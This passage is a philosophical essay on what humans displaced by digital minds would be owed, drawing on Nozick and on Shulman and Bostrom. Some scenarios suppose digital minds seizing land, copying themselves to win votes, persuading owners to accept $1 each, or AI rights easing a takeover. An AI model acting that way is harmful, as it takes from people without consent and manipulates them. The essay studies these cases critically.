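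None of these payments would compensate the people at home for a loss, since they have lost nothing that they were using. They are claiming a share of something the settlers did not make. The settlers can reply that the people at home did not make it either, but that justifies keeping the whole $50 million only if arriving first is enough to earn the value of the bare land as well as the value of what the settlers built on it.

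## What would humans displaced for the benefit of digital minds be owed?

Digital minds would need computers, electricity and land in places that people already own, whereas the settlers' island was empty when they arrived. If digital minds could make far better use of these resources than humans do, someone might take the resources without asking and pay the owners afterwards. Nobody seems to have applied Nozick's contrast between full and market compensation to this case, so an answer has to draw on his examples and on what philosophers have written about digital minds.

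### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The term replaces Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick meant the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom treat it as a real prospect and describe nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries.

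Some of these ways involve fairly ordinary minds that take few resources to run. People can copy software as fast as they can build hardware for it. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, that energy would support 120 times as much life. Computer clocks also run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

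Digital minds could also have more well-being than humans because of what they feel or want. Human pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance. Evolution may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers of digital minds could leave out these limits. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, they could build a mind whose only desire is for someone to press a red button once. If it consists in knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might surpass us in those too.

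*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that outnumbering humans is different from using resources more efficiently. It also expresses doubt that some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, and suggests that a mind that never tired of one pleasure might never do anything else. These are fair objections to some items on the list, but the low cost of running a digital mind would matter on almost any view that gives such minds moral status.

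For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. The median probability they gave that someone will have created a digital mind by 2050 was 50 per cent. They also estimated how much of all digital welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare ten years after the first digital mind was created, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, and the most common was zero. Some respondents doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that companies would have any reason to build such minds.

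However, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the total welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. A large population of cheap, ordinary minds could compete for resources as much as a few extraordinary ones. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important. They also counted only systems with subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that some digital minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences, and that philosophers disagree about whether such desires would support strong claims about welfare.

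### All, nothing or 0.01 per cent

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that simple utilitarianism, if everyone complied with it, would require us to give all our resources to any super-beneficiaries that exist and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. Someone who sees no moral reason to create happy beings could object to creating super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would overwhelm ours. But these arguments don't help once super-beneficiaries exist.

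The deontological reply is that giving your own possessions to someone who would benefit more is generous but not required, and that giving away other people's possessions is wrong. Being able to make better use of the strip of land doesn't make a builder its owner, and the same goes for a digital mind. *Questions about and Objections to* the paper cautions that philosophers usually count contractualist theories as deontological, and that at least one has argued that these theories demand as much help for others as utilitarianism does. The deontological reply doesn't settle what the takers owe if they go ahead anyway.

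Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get 100 per cent of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100 per cent.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

To someone who wants to maximise total well-being, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they suggest, C may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as A, because digital minds could make the total so large. It therefore seems attractive to make A and B less likely in order to make C more likely.

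They defend C as a compromise that hedges against moral error, respects the variety of moral views and might prevent conflict. But C is not compensation, because a person whose farm the digital minds had taken would have no greater claim under it than a person who had lost nothing.

*Questions about and Objections to* the paper also complains that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain the figure of 90 per cent. Presumably they think that extra resources matter less and less to people who already have a great deal. How much less can be worked out for the two utility functions used earlier for the gain of 10³⁰ times the holding. The last two columns below show how much of the benefit of policy A humans would get under policy C, counting only improvements on what they had before:

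| Total resources, as a multiple of what humans held before | Humans' resources under C, as a multiple of what they held before | Logarithmic utility | Bounded utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million | 100 | 33% | 99% |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 60% | Over 99.99% |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ | 87% | Almost 100% |

With bounded utility, 90 per cent is easy to reach. With logarithmic utility, the total would have to be 10⁴⁰ times what humans held before. If it were only 1,000 times what they held before, C would leave them with a tenth of what they started with and so would not even restore them to their original position.

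Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the three policies and tentatively suggest some minimum shares for humans. They think the most plausible minimum is that everybody should have access to a fantastically good life. A more ambitious minimum is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person. For eight billion people this comes to 0.0008 per cent, about a twelfth of what C provides. The most ambitious is that humanity should control something like 10 per cent of those resources, a thousand times what C provides.

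*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* calls some of the list "too conservative, too anthropomorphic" and doubts that its underlying concepts will survive the arrival of such powerful technology. Property may be one of those concepts, but the first people to lose land to digital minds would lose it under something like present law. The possibility that ownership might one day be obsolete would do little to console them.

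### Which displacements cross a boundary?

The clearest case is one where someone takes what humans own. Suppose a company seizes a river valley to power computers for digital minds and evicts the 10,000 people who own the land. The company has crossed their boundaries, as the builder crossed the strip owner's.

Digital minds might instead take the valley from its owners by vote. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds were a large majority, democratic principles would give them control over taxes and the system of property. A million digital minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber eight billion people after thirteen months. Nozick would regard the transfer as a boundary crossing however large the majority, because the owners did not consent.

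People who accept ordinary taxation need a narrower objection. They could say that humans accepted majority rule when nobody could manufacture a majority. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would change our constitutions, perhaps by making people share their voting power with their copies. A company that creates a billion minds to win a vote has no better claim to the valley than one that sends bulldozers. It is harder to object if the majority came about for other reasons and taxes humans and digital minds alike.

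Humans could also lose public support without losing any property. Suppose a government has $80 trillion a year for a basic income, which gives eight billion people $10,000 each. If 800 billion digital minds become eligible too, equal payments fall to $99 each. *Questions about and Objections to* the paper replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get. If a human needs $5,000 a year and a digital mind needs $50, the same budget covers everyone's needs exactly. But the budget falls short as soon as the digital population grows, so Shulman and Bostrom seem right that some limit on reproduction would also be necessary. On Nozick's theory, nobody has a right to a basic income, so a person who loses one is owed no compensation.

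Outbidding differs from forced displacement because the owners agree to sell. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally does not let AI systems own assets, and asks whether a thousand AI companions that inherited money might decide to buy an island. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for letting digital people hold property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

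If a landlord in the valley sells to the digital minds for ten times the old price, the landlord has bargained for a share of the surplus, but the tenant has to leave when the lease ends. The tenant may also struggle to pay rent anywhere else if competition from digital workers drives wages down towards the cost of running a computer. Yet nobody has crossed the tenant's boundary, because Nozick says that lowering someone's utility is not enough to cross one. People who own nothing therefore get the least from a theory of compensation for boundary crossings, and would do much better under a guarantee like C.

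Nozick recognises one limit. In a footnote he imagines a rich enemy who traps someone by buying all the land around them, and he says his proviso on transfers deals with such cases. If digital minds bought all the farmland, they might similarly owe something to people who could no longer eat, even if every sale was voluntary. But the proviso would not entitle those people to a share of the gains.

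Settling empty space displaces nobody. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the vast majority of future resources lie there, and that existing property arrangements do not provide a stable framework for them. Humans could claim a share of these resources on left-libertarian grounds, and a quadrillionth each looks like such a claim. The danger is that a society with access to space could grow far larger than the others and then take what they had with little loss to itself.

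### Restoration or a share

Suppose that $100,000 would make each owner in the valley as well off as before, or $1 billion in all, and that the digital minds will produce $1 trillion there after every other cost. Paying the owners only that amount would leave the company and the digital minds with $999 billion. Nozick's objection to one-sided gains applies here as much as it does to the builder, because it doesn't depend on who takes the land or how much they enjoy it. The company also had time to ask for the owners' consent, so the owners lost a veto they could have sold. If the eviction kills people, it may be impossible to compensate them for their deaths.

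If the digital minds instead already existed and would be shut down tonight without the valley's electricity, they would resemble the hiker in the blizzard, and restoration might be enough. But a company that keeps copying minds it cannot support is more like the thrill-seeker who walked into forty-three blizzards. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that prospective creators might have to post a bond to cover their offspring's needs, which would prevent many of these emergencies.

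A utilitarian will object to paying the owners anything above the $1 billion. If $50 runs a digital mind for a year, another $1 billion could fund 20 million years of digital life, and the owners would gain far less from the money than the digital minds would.

The third policy suggests a reply. The extra $1 billion is only 0.1 per cent of what the valley will produce, so the digital minds can double the owners' compensation and still keep 99.8 per cent. It seems reckless to refuse a small payment that might be owed when they would gain so little in proportion.

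This reply is good, but it will persuade some utilitarians more than others. Someone who is certain that only total well-being matters will care about the 20 million years and not about the percentage. It is meant for those who think they might be wrong, or who want humans to cooperate. It also depends on an enormous surplus, because if the valley would produce only $1.5 billion, there would be no second billion to pay.

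Because of diminishing returns, 0.01 per cent might be nearly as good for humans as everything, but a much smaller share might also be nearly as good as 0.01 per cent. In the table's third row, cutting the humans' share to a hundredth of its size would still leave them with over 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit if their utility is bounded. A utilitarian could therefore accept that the owners deserve a share and still argue for a tiny one.

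Restoration has its own problem when the takers are very persuasive. In another footnote, Nozick asks, without answering, whether victims should be indifferent at the time of the act or at the time of payment. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade. If digital minds could persuade the valley's owners to be delighted with $1 each, that payment would count as full compensation by the owners' later preferences. Using the preferences they had before the taking would be safer.

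### The gain that depends on the taking

Digital minds cannot transfer their well-being to humans. A blissful mind that takes a farmer's electricity has to compensate the farmer with money, energy, work or something else it can transfer. This makes it much harder to find a surplus for compensation than discussions of super-beneficiaries suggest.

Suppose the farmer gets one unit of well-being from a unit of electricity and the digital mind gets a thousand. If the mind takes the electricity, total well-being rises by 999. But if the farmer will accept only a unit of electricity in return, the mind has to give back as much as it took, which leaves no surplus to divide. A utilitarian who favours the transfer therefore has to object to restoration itself.

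A surplus appears if the farmer would accept something the mind can provide with fewer resources, such as medical research, or if the mind can use the electricity to produce more than it took. The share therefore depends on the wealth digital minds create, not on how much they enjoy it.

The payment also depends on where else the digital minds could create that value. If they could produce $990 billion at an uninhabited site, the valley is worth only $10 billion more to them than the alternative. As with the builder's second-best strip, this reduces the surplus over restoration, here to $9 billion. An equal split would give each owner $550,000, including the $100,000 for the loss. If there were no other site, an equal split would give each owner about $50 million.

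Sunlight is a more extreme example. The Earth receives roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Digital minds could surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave a gap for the Earth's light. If they closed the gap, they would cross the boundaries of everyone whose crops died, but gain less than a billionth more energy. Even if they had to give that whole gain to humans, it would be far less than 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output, which is over 200,000 times the light that reaches the Earth.

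So once digital minds can build elsewhere, compensation for what humans hold on Earth could not justify a share as large as C's. A share that large would need a different basis, such as common ownership of space or the compromise that Shulman and Bostrom recommend.

Humans have a stronger claim at the beginning, when digital minds cannot yet build anywhere else. Every mine, power station and launch site would belong to some person, company or government. If humanity could refuse as a single group, it could block everything that followed, and so could bargain for a large share of it. But the owners would probably compete to sell, as the owners of ten similar strips would, and nobody has shown that a fair price should be set as if they were one seller.

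The digital minds can also argue that their own work produces much of the gain. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs whose goals fit with human interests may deserve compensation for the great benefits they confer. They add that AIs with conflicting goals may deserve it for the restrictions humans place on them for public safety, much as Nozick's driver with epilepsy might. If the same humans and digital minds have claims on each other, a fair settlement would have to count both sets of claims.

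### Who should pay

So far the company and the digital minds have counted as one side, but they may be separate parties with very different amounts of money. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the experts' median estimates were that companies would produce 65 per cent of digital minds in the first decade and governments 15 per cent. A company might seize the valley, create minds there and go bankrupt, leaving the minds in possession of the land. They did nothing wrong, and most of them did not exist when the company evicted the owners.

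*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* defends the principle that innocent beneficiaries of a wrong can owe something to its victims, especially when the wrongdoer cannot compensate them. In one of its examples, people in an upstream village catch and store so many fish that a village downstream goes hungry. Nobody knew the fish could run out. The article holds that the upstream villagers should give up some of the stored fish, as should any descendants who have inherited it.

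The philosopher Simon Caney objects to applying the principle across generations. On his account, someone benefits if they are better off than they would otherwise have been. Without the Industrial Revolution, different people would have been born, so it did not make anyone alive today better off. The digital minds in the valley could make the same argument, since they would never have existed without the eviction.

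*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* gives several replies. One is that a person can benefit from being put into a good condition even if they would not otherwise have existed. Another is that people can benefit from later policies once they exist, so a digital mind that goes on using the valley benefits from each decision not to return it. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith proposes looking at holdings instead of persons, and asking who would have had what if the world had gone as it should. This seems the best answer for the valley, because the evicted owners would still have had the land, whoever else existed.

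These replies support restoring what the owners lost better than they support giving them a share of the gains. Under the principle, beneficiaries should address the victims' hardship, which here comes to $1 billion. One of its defenders, Robert Goodin, compares the benefits of a wrong to goods with a tainted title. On that comparison, the digital minds might have to give up more than the owners lost. But it doesn't show that the owners should receive the excess, just as the wrongfulness of the builder's profit didn't show that the strip's owner should have it.

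Some beneficiaries would also be unable to pay. If competition drives digital workers' wages down to the cost of running them, a mind could have a wonderful life but no savings, and charging it for its share of the valley might force it to shut down. The money from its work would have gone to whoever owns the computers. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems might be persons with political claims whether or not they are sentient. If so, a system that isn't sentient could own the valley and grow rich from it without enjoying anything. Both cases are reasons to charge those who hold the resources rather than those who gain the most well-being.

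A reasonable order would start with the company, which should pay both restoration and any share of the gains until its assets run out. Whoever holds the valley or its profits should pay next, up to the value of what they hold. If a government has to use general taxes, most of the money will come from people who neither took the land nor gained from it. They might fairly help to restore the owners, as they would after a flood, but they have no gains to share.

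Copying can make it unclear who owes the compensation. Suppose the digital mind that seized the valley then makes a million copies of itself, each of which remembers doing it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, just as we hold a person responsible today for what they did years ago. If the copies owe a single debt jointly, the mind can't escape it by copying itself and deleting the original. Joint debt also prevents the valley's owners from collecting the full amount a million times, which they could do if each copy owed it separately.
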